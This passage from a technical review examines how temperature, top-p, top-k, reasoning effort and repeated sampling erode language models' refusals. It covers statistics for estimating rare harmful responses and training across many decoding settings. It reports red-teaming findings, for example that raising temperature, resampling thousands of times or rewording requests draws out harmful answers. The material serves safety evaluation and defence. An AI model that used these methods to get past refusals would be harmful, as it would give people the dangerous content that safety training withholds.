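Results on disguised requests are mixed too. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested several models at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1.0 with prompts designed to get around refusals. Most models produced harmful responses more often at higher temperatures, and the responses tended to contain more usable detail. For Qwen2.5-32B the rate rose from 87.4% to 90.1%, but for Qwen3-8B it fell from 86.7% to 84.2%. Both models already produced harmful responses to most of these prompts at temperature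 0, so a higher temperature had little room to raise the rate.

### Temperature, top-p and top-k

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied temperature, top-p and top-k separately. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and the paper's method, PreSafe, trains them to decide whether a request is safe before that reasoning begins. The researchers tested two PreSafe models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on harmful prompts from StrongReject, which consists of direct requests, and WildJailbreak, which disguises them.

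Harmful responses generally became more common as each setting allowed more randomness. Temperature had the largest effect, with harmful responses to WildJailbreak rising sharply above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, though very high values still reduced safety. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in two reasoning models of similar size without this training. When they raised the temperature to 1.2, the share of prompts for which all five of the 7B model's responses were safe fell from 30% to below 20%, but changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.

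Top-p could still matter despite the agreement between these studies. At a high temperature, it can suddenly stop excluding tokens that begin a complying response, so a test that varies top-p only at a moderate temperature could miss the effect.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in this experiment, and it tended to label too many responses harmful. Compared with the combined verdicts of four judge models, it caught 98% of harmful responses, but about 23% of the responses it flagged were harmless. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact rates. However, the judge may make more mistakes on the less coherent text that high temperatures produce, and these errors add up over many samples.

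Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, varied temperature, top-p and top-k together. In their method, the model writes a decision to comply or refuse before its reply, and reinforcement learning rewards the right decision. They tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with and without this training on 104 direct requests from AdvBench. Each version gave twelve responses per request over a grid of the three settings, plus a greedy response for comparison.

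The trained models almost never switched to complying. The untrained Llama switched in a few sampled decisions, and about two-thirds of the resulting responses were harmful. But even with twelve attempts per request, no version gave a harmful response to more than 9% of requests.

Some versions also allowed a safe redirection instead of a refusal. For Qwen3-8B, 20 to 30% of the sampled decisions in these versions differed from the greedy decision, but every change was between refusing and redirecting, and no response was harmful. A high flip rate can therefore be harmless, as it partly was in Larsen's results. Twelve responses spread over a grid of settings are also too few to show which combination is most dangerous for a given prompt.

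Most of these experiments stop at temperature 1.0 or slightly above, although Howard and colleagues found that models preserve fewer of their refusals as the temperature rises towards 2.0.

### Larger models and reasoning effort

Few of these experiments used large models, so it isn't clear whether large models' refusals are more stable. Jiang and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, with greedy decoding and with the sampling settings that developers recommended. R1's responses to StrongReject were safe 84.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 93.7% with sampling. But the greedy test used all 310 prompts and the sampling test used only 60 of them, so the difference may come from the change in prompts. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* included models with 80 billion parameters but tested each only at its default settings.

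There is more evidence that reasoning effort matters in a large model. Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning a model writes before its answer, whereas temperature changes how the software draws each token. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on harmful requests broken into fragments and scattered through a long text. The model had to combine the fragments to identify the request.

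Averaged over texts of different lengths, the share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Without the surrounding text, the share rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. At low effort, most failures happened because the model assembled the request correctly but did not recognise it as harmful.

More reasoning does not always make models safer. Chen and colleagues found that three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became safer on StrongReject as they were allowed less reasoning. Turning reasoning off reduced the 7B model's harmful-response rate from 70.9% to 3.1%, but also lowered its mathematics competition score from 50.0% to 19.3%. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 models were safer than usual both when they skipped reasoning and when they had to reason for longer.

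The difference may depend on how obvious the harm is. StrongReject requests are openly harmful, so a model can refuse them at once, and a long chain of thought gives it more chances to justify answering. A harmful request scattered through a document takes some reasoning to recognise. The models were also trained differently, so these experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

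Reasoning also gives temperature more chances to affect the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less when it had to continue from one fixed chain of thought. Much of the randomness therefore enters during the reasoning. To measure how stable a reasoning model's refusals are, testers need to sample new reasoning each time and repeat the test at each effort level users can choose. Some hosted models no longer let users change the temperature, but changing the effort level, where the provider allows it, can still change whether the model refuses.

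## Experiments that ask the same question many times

Even if a provider fixes every generation setting, a harmful response that is very unlikely in one attempt can become likely when someone sends the same prompt thousands of times.

### The chance of at least one harmful response

Write p for the harmful-response probability of one prompt under fixed settings. A single response is harmless with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so n responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one harmful response is

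1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, this chance is 9.5% after 100 responses, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. The formula assumes that p stays the same across attempts. On a hosted model, p may change because providers can replace a model without changing its name, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

A test set contains many prompts, each with its own p. Using the average p in the formula overstates how quickly harmful responses appear across the set. Suppose one prompt in ten has a p of 10% and the other nine have a p of 0.01%, so the average is about 1%.

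| Responses per prompt | Formula with the average p | True share of prompts with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 64% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 67% |

After 100 responses, the riskiest prompt has almost certainly produced a harmful one, and more attempts at it add nothing to the count. The other nine each take thousands of attempts to produce one. This happens with any mix of prompts, because (1 − p)^n is convex in p, so its average over the prompts is never smaller than its value at the average p.

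With many prompts, the curve at large n depends on how many of them have a p close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose that near zero the density of p across prompts is c · p^(α−1). The share of prompts without a harmful response after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n. Substituting p = z/n turns (1 − z/n)^n into approximately e^(−z) when n is large, and integrating over z gives

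share without a harmful response ≈ c · Γ(α) · n^(−α)

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is a constant for any given α. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than (1 − p)^n. With α = 0.3, drawing ten times as many responses only halves the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful one. If every prompt had the same p, ten times as many responses would reduce that share from 50% to 0.1%.

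Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if p has this kind of distribution near zero. They checked the theory against repeated attempts to get Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B models to respond harmfully to 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over prompts, the results followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B. That model gave a harmful response to every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the curve.

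A slowly rising curve can look like one that has reached its limit. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found more harmful behaviour with every increase in the number of samples, but each increase added less beyond a moderate number. A power law would produce the same pattern even if every prompt eventually led to a harmful response.

### Sampling thousands of responses per prompt

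Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argued early on, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, that a model should be judged by its distribution of responses instead of its greedy response. They sampled 1,024 responses to each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench from Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and scored each response's toxicity with a classifier. For all three models, testing only the greedy response underestimated the average toxicity of sampled responses.

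They also proposed reporting an upper bound on p as well as the observed rate. For a yes-or-no judge they used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which at 95% confidence is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of seeing no more harmful responses than were observed. If none of 1,024 responses is harmful, the bound solves (1 − p)^1024 = 0.05, which gives 0.29%, so the model may still produce a harmful response about once in 340 attempts. If one is harmful, the bound is 0.46%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so in a test of 100 queries, up to five bounds may be too low on average.

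For judges that give graded scores, Scholten and colleagues used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the chance that a response exceeds a given score, for all scores at once. It adds the same margin whatever the observed rate. With 1,024 responses and 95% confidence, that margin is 3.8 percentage points, which is too wide for rare failures. A tester looking for rare failures does better to choose a score threshold in advance and use the yes-or-no bound.

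The same paper tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model's greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%. Training had changed the most likely answer, but sampling could still produce the old one.

Angell and colleagues sampled about ten times as many responses per query. They used the 313 harmful queries in StrongReject in plain wording and drew 10,000 responses per query from each of five instruction-tuned models at temperature 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million. The benchmark's fine-tuned judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. For comparison, they drew one greedy response per query.

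| Model | Harmful greedy response | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of queries | 99.5% of queries |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, gave a harmful response to one query under greedy decoding and to 56 under sampling. The number of samples also changed the safety ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With few samples per query, Llama gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more. A developer who compared the two using few samples could therefore choose the one that gives harmful responses to more queries in heavy use.

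The table's columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of responses. Repetition clearly accounts for much of the increase, because the count kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more responses at temperature 1.0. But we can't tell from the table how much the count would have risen with a single response at that temperature.

The right-hand column also counts a query with one harmful response in 10,000 the same as a query with 5,000. For a single user, a p of 0.01% may matter little, because finding the harmful response means reading or automatically sorting thousands of refusals. It matters more to a provider that answers millions of such requests. The count also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 50 requests at temperature 0.8, and the share of requests with at least one harmful response was 50%, 80% or 100%,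 depending on which of three judges was used.

Each of these probabilities applies only to one exact wording of a request, so sampling one wording 10,000 times is a poor substitute for testing several. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries, with no attempt to get around refusals. Rewording often changed the estimated p by several orders of magnitude. On a subset of 100 queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 responses for 11% of queries with the original wording, and for 61% with the riskiest rewording of each query. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

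### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 responses to every query is expensive, and most of them are refusals. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw k responses from a proposal model, which is a version of the tested model more prone to harmful output, and correct for the difference. If P is the tested model's probability for a response, Q is the proposal's, and J is the judge's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

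p ≈ (1/k) · Σ_i J(x, y_i) · P(y_i | x) / Q(y_i | x)

The ratio P/Q is the weight of a response. For example, suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt, and two of them are harmful.

| Response | Tested model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 60% | not needed |
| Harmful response A | 0.06% | 30% | 0.002 |
| Harmful response B | 0.04% | 10% | 0.004 |

The true p is 0.1%. Ten draws from the proposal might give six refusals, three copies of A and one of B. The refusals count as zero and the others add up to 3 × 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.01. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.001, or 0.1%. Ten draws from the tested model itself would contain no harmful response 99% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

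The weights exactly cancel the proposal's bias. The proposal produces A 500 times as often as the tested model does, so each A counts as 1/500. It produces B 250 times as often, so each B counts as 1/250. Individual estimates still vary, but much less than with ordinary sampling. In this example, reaching a typical error of 10% takes about 180 draws from the proposal, compared with about 100,000 from the tested model.

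The ideal proposal would never refuse and would draw A 60% of the time and B 40%, which are their shares of the harmful probability. Both weights would then be 0.001, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But calculating those shares requires already knowing the harmful probability. Angell and colleagues therefore compared a range of proposals on a tenth of the queries, picked the one whose estimates should vary least, and used it for all the queries.

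Real models have far more than three possible responses, and the saving is smaller than in the example. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for both behaviours at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest. Calculating the weights requires the tested model's exact probabilities, and building the proposal requires the model's parameters, so someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use the method.

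Importance sampling can fail without warning if the proposal misses some kinds of harmful response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the proposal in the example produces B only 0.01% of the time instead of 10%, so that the weight of B rises to 4. In 999 of every 1,000 runs of ten draws, B never appears and the estimate is typically near 0.06%. In the remaining run, B appears once and the estimate jumps to about 40%. The average over all runs is still correct, but no single run is close. A tester who repeated the estimate a few times would probably get consistent answers that were all too low.

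Such estimates are also hard to check. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with ordinary sampling of 10,000 responses, which is itself imprecise for rare events. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with any p between about 0.05% and 0.18%. The researchers left out queries that produced no harmful response in 10,000 because they had nothing to compare those estimates with. Some of the paper's estimates are far below 0.05%, including one of five in a trillion, and have no independent support.

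Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and compared the results with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Averaged over five runs, the method's estimates were off by 31% for a disinformation request, 44% for a harassment request and 129% for a request about illegal goods. However, these events were not very rare, with probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. At such rates, ordinary sampling with the same budget should typically be off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%. The retest suggests that importance sampling is a poor choice for fairly common failures, but it doesn't show how well the method works for probabilities near one in 10,000, where the saving matters most.

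Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the tested model. The method pauses partway through a batch of responses, copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. In the same retest, its errors were between 14% and 26%.

The alternative also stays more accurate when the definition of harm changes. In a test on a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story and reused their existing samples. The importance-sampling estimate was within 3% of the reference at the original threshold but 58% too low at the lowest one, because the proposal seldom produced the milder cases. The alternative's best versions stayed within about 3%. Safety policies change often, so a developer may value this as much as accuracy on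 the original definition.

Yang and colleagues tested a different form of importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion, chosen so that they could establish the true probabilities by other means. On GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples fell within about a factor of 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two models whose risks differ by a factor of three. The experiments used small models, and most of the events, such as the appearance of particular tokens, were much simpler than a harmful answer.

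### Predicting risk at large N

Another way to save samples is to draw a few responses per prompt and extrapolate to many. The obvious method is to put each prompt's observed rate of harmful responses, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one harmful response in N attempts. This underestimates the risk because any prompt with no harmful responses in the small sample gets an estimated risk of zero, however large N is.

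Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate the whole distribution of p across prompts. Their method, SABER, assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that best explain the number of harmful responses to each prompt. A beta distribution behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, so the share of prompts without a harmful response falls as N^(−α), the same power law as before. If F_n is the share of prompts with at least one harmful response after n attempts, the prediction for N attempts is

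F_N ≈ 1 − (1 − F_n) · (n/N)^α

Suppose that 75% of prompts have produced a harmful response after 100 attempts and that α is 0.37. At 1,000 attempts, the remaining 25% shrinks by a factor of 10^0.37, or about 2.3, to 10.7%, giving a prediction of 89.3%. In a similar case in the paper, with GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method predicted 77.2%, while the measured figure was 92.6%.

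Feng and colleagues tested twelve combinations of attack, model and judge on 159 HarmBench prompts, making 10,000 attempts per prompt to establish the true rates. When SABER used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the result of 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest average error for any combination was about 6 points. An earlier paper, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), addressed a similar problem, predicting results for up to 1,000 attempts from 100 or fewer.

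SABER's errors tend to be underestimates, which are worse than overestimates in a safety test. The beta assumption passed a statistical check in nine of the twelve combinations. Some of the failures had too many prompts with a p near 0 or 1 for a single smooth curve to fit well. The basic model also implies that every prompt eventually produces a harmful response. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that lets some prompts have a p of exactly zero, but these are hard to distinguish in a small test from prompts with a p of one in a million. Extrapolating ten times beyond the data, as they did, is much safer than extrapolating a thousand times beyond it.

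Their attempts also differed from those of Angell and colleagues because each one changed the prompt as well as drawing a new response. The p in SABER is therefore the success rate of a whole attack, averaged over the prompts it generates. The same mathematics applies to a fixed prompt, but α would have to be refitted, and the accuracy figures may not hold.

A provider also needs to know about queries it has not tested. Angell and colleagues approach this through extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose p is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a p above τ is

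1 − F(τ)^n

This is the same formula as for repeated sampling, with queries in place of responses. If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries does is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries and used it to predict the risk on the other 70%. The predictions were close to the measured values. But they had 25 rewordings of each original query and split the full set at random, so nearly every original query had rewordings in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it on new subjects.

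Angell and colleagues read F directly from the measured values, so their method never predicts a risk above the highest p in the evaluation set, however many queries follow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a limiting curve from extreme value theory, which can extend beyond the observed maximum. Because p takes a lot of work to estimate, the paper uses the probability of particular handwritten completions instead. Both approaches assume that future queries resemble the evaluation queries. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people may adapt their queries to the model, which its forecasts do not cover.

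### What one temperature leaves unknown

The experiments give good evidence that safety training often makes harmful responses rare without eliminating them, at least in open models of up to about 14 billion parameters. They give much weaker evidence about other generation settings, because Angell et al. and Feng et al. both sampled the tested models at temperature 1, and every p they estimated applies to that temperature.

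A model that gives no harmful responses in tests at one temperature can still pose a substantial risk at another. For about 82% of the queries, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response in 10,000 attempts per query, so the probability p of a harmful response to each of these queries is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If one choice between a refusing and a complying token determines the whole response, a p of 0.03% at temperature 1 becomes 1.7% at temperature 2, or about one response in 59.

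Knowing p exactly at temperature 1 is not enough to predict p at temperature 2, because the change also depends on how the model divides that probability among complying openings. Repeated sampling measures only the total. In the earlier examples, a total of 0.1% at temperature 1 rose to 3.1% at temperature 2 if a single complying opening held all of it, and to 24% if a hundred shared it. With top-p 0.95 at temperature 1, the total would be zero in both cases.

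The extrapolations also change with temperature. In the two-token model, sampling at temperature T raises small values of p to roughly the power 1/T, which multiplies the exponent α by T. If α is 0.3 at temperature 1, sampling ten times as many responses halves the share of prompts with no harmful response. At temperature 2, α is 0.6, and the same increase cuts that share to a quarter of its previous value. A SABER forecast fitted at temperature 1 would therefore underestimate both the risk at temperature 2 and how fast it grows with more attempts.

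Measuring everything directly by repeating the 10,000-response experiment under 20 combinations of temperature and truncation would take about 63 million responses per model. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per prompt and setting. When none of the 49 is harmful, the upper bound on p is still about 6%.

Importance sampling could in principle reuse responses from one setting to estimate p under another by reweighting them. But the estimate would miss any response that top-p or min-p excludes under the first setting, because that response can never be sampled. Sampling without truncation avoids this problem but leaves the weights unstable, because each response's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If every ratio in a 200-token response is 1.05, the weight is about 17,000.

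## Training on responses drawn under many generation settings

Safety training that samples responses under only one generation setting may miss failures that occur under others. Huang and colleagues proposed sampling under many settings in 2023 and called the method generation-aware alignment. Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for language models, lists training on outputs from diverse decoding strategies first among the possible fixes in its vulnerability database. *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* (2024), a survey, cites the work as a sign that alignment procedures need to be more comprehensive. No later paper appears to report how well the training worked, and no independent test of it seems to exist. The case for it therefore rests on calculations about rare failures and on experiments with related methods.

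### The procedure

Diverse-generation training repeats five steps:

1. Choose a set of generation settings and a probability q(s) for each setting s.
2. For each training prompt, draw several settings from q and sample a response under each.
3. Have a judge label every response as safe, harmful or incoherent.
4. Update the model so that safe responses become more likely and harmful ones less likely.
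5. Mix in ordinary tasks to keep the model useful, then start again with the updated model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning averages the reward over prompts x and responses y, with one fixed setting s_0:

maximise E_(x ~ D) E_(y ~ P_s0(· | x)) [r(x, y)]

Here D is the collection of training prompts. Diverse-generation training adds an average over settings:

maximise E_(x ~ D) E_(s ~ q) E_(y ~ P_s(· | x)) [r(x, y)]

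If the reward is 0 for a harmful response and 1 for any other, the second expression equals one minus the harmful-response probability h(x, s) averaged over prompts and settings. Training then lowers that probability across the whole mix, whereas ordinary training lowers it at s_0 and affects other settings only indirectly. A developer can subtract the usual KL penalty from either objective.

The ordinary tasks enter as a second loss:

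minimise α · (safety loss) + (1 − α) · (ordinary-task loss)

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used this form, with α = 0.2, for a related method in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. For the ordinary tasks, they trained the model to reproduce the answers it had given to harmless instructions before the safety training. Fraser and colleagues have some evidence that a model's own answers are a good choice. They found that fine-tuning models on human-written answers to harmless questions made them much more harmful than fine-tuning them on their own answers to the same questions.

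Training on ordinary tasks also keeps the model from becoming safer at temperature 2 by simply doubling all its scores. Doubling them would make the model behave at temperature 2 exactly as it used to at temperature 1, so people who raise the temperature to get more varied stories would lose that variety. It would also make the model overconfident on ordinary text at temperature 1, which would raise the ordinary-task loss.

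### Why higher temperatures expose more failures

Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request one time in a million at temperature 1. Training runs that sample 10,000 responses at that temperature will contain an average of 0.01 such failures, and 99% of the runs will contain none. In the two-token model, temperature 2 raises the probability to about one in a thousand, so 10,000 responses will contain an average of ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. If only half the responses use temperature 2, the average is still five.

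If training never samples an opening, it also never samples the text that would follow it. Qi and colleagues point out that in RLHF, once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it receives hardly any penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening.

The objective itself also becomes more sensitive to rare failures. Let Δ be the score gap between the refusing and the complying token, and p_c(T) the probability of complying at temperature T. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, the average reward rises with Δ at a rate of

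p_c(T) · (1 − p_c(T)) / T

For the one-in-a-million failure, the reward gained per unit increase in the gap is about 0.000001 at temperature 1 and 0.0005 at temperature 2. This 500-fold difference matters because a model needs a wide gap to stay safe at the higher temperature.

Real models produce failures often enough to train on. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten responses to each at temperature 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Some of the prompts were harmless and the model had refused them by mistake, so not all of these responses are failures. A developer would have to label the responses for harm, since rewarding every refusal would reinforce mistaken refusals.

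### Which settings to include

The settings that Huang and colleagues used to weaken refusals may look like a natural training mix. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which reused them to test compressed models, lists 49 settings: 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1.00, nine top-k values from 1 to 500, and 20 top-p values from 0.05 to 1.00.

Such a list works better for testing than for finding rare failures to train on, because none of its temperatures is above 1 and, in the two-token model, a rare complying start becomes rarer as the temperature falls. Spreading samples evenly over the 20 temperatures would find the one-in-a-million failure about eleven times less often than sampling at temperature 1 alone. The mix has to include temperatures above 1 to make this failure common enough to find.

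Training should also include responses sampled at low temperatures, which are riskier on prompts where the harmful response is the most likely one. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) found that the share of programs without security flaws from the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model rose from 27% at temperature 0 to 44% at 0.8. Each figure comes from only 81 programs, but the share rose at every step in between. Insecure code is a different problem from a failed refusal, and a developer who wants to train against both needs samples from both ends of the temperature range.

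The training mix should also include the settings people use, including the developer's own recommendation, but how often people use each setting is a poor guide to how many samples it should get. If 1% of use happens at temperature 2 and the training mix copies that share, 10,000 responses include only 100 at temperature 2, with an average of 0.1 failures among them. A developer who cares about the people using temperature 2 has to sample high temperatures far more often than they occur in normal use.

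### Supervised or preference loss

Finding a failure is useful only if the loss has enough slope to correct it. In the simplest supervised option, the developer discards the harmful response, writes or samples a refusal to the same prompt, and trains the model on that refusal. But the slope of this loss is only as large as p_c, so if p_c is one in a million at temperature 1, training on the refusal barely changes the model, however the developer found the failure. Dividing the scores by 2 inside the loss raises the slope to 0.0005, the same as before.

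A preference loss uses the failure directly. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, DPO minimises

−log σ( β · [log(π(y_w)/π_0(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_0(y_l))] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), π is the model in training and π_0 is the model before training. With a refusing token as y_w and a complying token as y_l, the bracket is simply the growth of the score gap, Δ − Δ_0. The slope at the start is −β/2 whether the complying token has a probability of one in ten or one in a million. With β = 0.1, that is 50,000 times the supervised slope at temperature 1 for the one-in-a-million failure. The slope shrinks only by about half by the time the gap has grown by 10.

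Preference training works well with varied settings because sampling at high temperature turns up rare failures and the loss penalizes each one at full strength. One-in-a-million failures therefore count as much per pair as common ones, so a developer may want to limit how many pairs come from extreme settings. Wrong labels do more damage for the same reason. If 10,000 responses contain ten real failures and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the training set gains about 100 harmless responses marked as harmful. Flagged responses are few enough that a second judge or a person can check them.

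### When the sampler and the trained model differ

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because its usual update rule assumes that each response came from the distribution that training is changing. Sampling at temperature 2 and then computing the update from the probabilities at temperature 1 breaks this assumption.

The standard correction is importance sampling, but here it would undo most of the benefit. The rare complying start is a thousand times as common at temperature 2, so each occurrence would get a weight of a thousandth. Ten failures would together count as 0.01 of a failure, which is the average at temperature 1. The estimate would be less noisy, but training would put no more pressure on the model. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which studied mismatches caused by rounding, notes that the usual remedies for unstable weights are to cap them or drop responses with extreme ones,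 and that both bring back the bias the weights were meant to remove.

It makes more sense to apply each response's settings in the update as well. The trainer divides the scores by the temperature used to sample the response and, at each step, gives zero probability to the tokens that truncation removed. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes how to do this for top-p by setting the scores of the removed tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The sampling program must record the temperature and the tokens that survived each step. The update then follows the many-settings objective instead of the one for temperature 1.

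Leaving the mismatch uncorrected can ruin a training run. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) studied its effect on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens. In the training they examined, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, and a positive advantage makes the response more likely. They proved that under a mismatch, adding the same constant to every advantage changes entropy in a direction that depends on the sampler, whereas without a mismatch it would make no difference on average. If the sampler is sharper than the model, as with truncation or a temperature below 1, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. At temperatures above 1 without truncation, both effects reverse.

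A temperature above 1 followed by truncation can raise or lower entropy, depending on the model's probabilities. This complicates diverse-generation training, because this combination is the main way to get readable text at high temperatures. In a mix of settings, some could also raise entropy while others lower it.

Sampling from a truncated distribution but updating the full one can quickly damage a model. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics problems, sampling with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. When they counted over-long answers as failures, accuracy on new problems fell from 46% to 28% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When they applied truncation in the update too, accuracy reached 69% after 100 steps. In shorter runs, importance weights left 98% of the effect in place. Reweighting the sampled tokens cannot remove the effect under truncation,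 because the excluded tokens never appear in the sample.

Many developers avoid the problem by keeping sampling simple. Wang and colleagues surveyed technical reports and public recipes for this kind of training. Of the 55 entries in their main count that disclosed how they sampled, 46 used no truncation and the same temperature in sampling and training, while seven had an uncorrected mismatch. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* also used temperature 1 with top-p and top-k switched off. These recipes are mostly for teaching reasoning, not safety, but they suggest that a developer who wants varied settings will have to change some standard practice.

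### Incoherent text

A common objection to sampling at high temperatures is that the model will learn from gibberish. This risk depends on how the responses are labeled. If the judge can only choose between safe and harmful, it will probably label most garbled responses safe, and training will then reward the model for answering harmful requests with nonsense. A third label for garbled responses lets the developer discard them.

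In group-based training, it matters how the developer discards garbled responses. Suppose a prompt gets eight responses: six refusals with a reward of 1 and two garbled responses. If the garbled ones count as 0 in the group average but are left out of the update, the average is 0.75 and each refusal gets an advantage of +0.25, even though there was no harmful response to compare it with. If the developer drops them before taking the average, each refusal gets an advantage of zero. Wang and colleagues found that the first approach, applied to over-long answers, was enough to reverse the direction of entropy drift. With matched distributions, the choice made almost no difference to entropy.

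Truncation prevents much of the gibberish, but it can also hide the failures. Even at temperature 2, both top-p 0.95 and min-p with a base of 0.05 would exclude the one-in-a-million complying start, and the ten failures in 10,000 responses would drop to none. A much lighter cutoff, such as min-p with a base of 0.0005, would keep that start and still remove any token more than about four million times less likely than the top one at temperature 1. That excludes the one-in-a-billion nonsense tokens in the earlier example, but it would let through more odd words later in a response, where many continuations are plausible. A developer therefore has to balance keeping samples readable against catching rare failures, and can include several truncation rules in the mix.

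### A tested relative: A2D

The closest published test of the idea uses a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. The order is a generation setting. The software can fill the blanks from left to right, from right to left, at random, or starting with those where the model's predictions are most confident. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained such models to refuse at any position and tested them under five orders.

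Their training takes a harmful request x with a harmful answer y and hides a random set M of the answer's tokens. The share of hidden tokens is itself random, from almost none to all of them. In place of each hidden token, the model learns to predict a marker that ends the text:

minimise −Σ_(i in M) log p_i(end marker | x, the tokens of y outside M)

For safe answers, including refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to restore the original tokens as usual. The random gaps resemble the half-finished texts a model might face under any generation order, so training doesn't have to go through the orders one by one. According to the paper's appendix, training used 3,021 examples, 1,733 of them harmful, but the main text gives a figure of 30,000.

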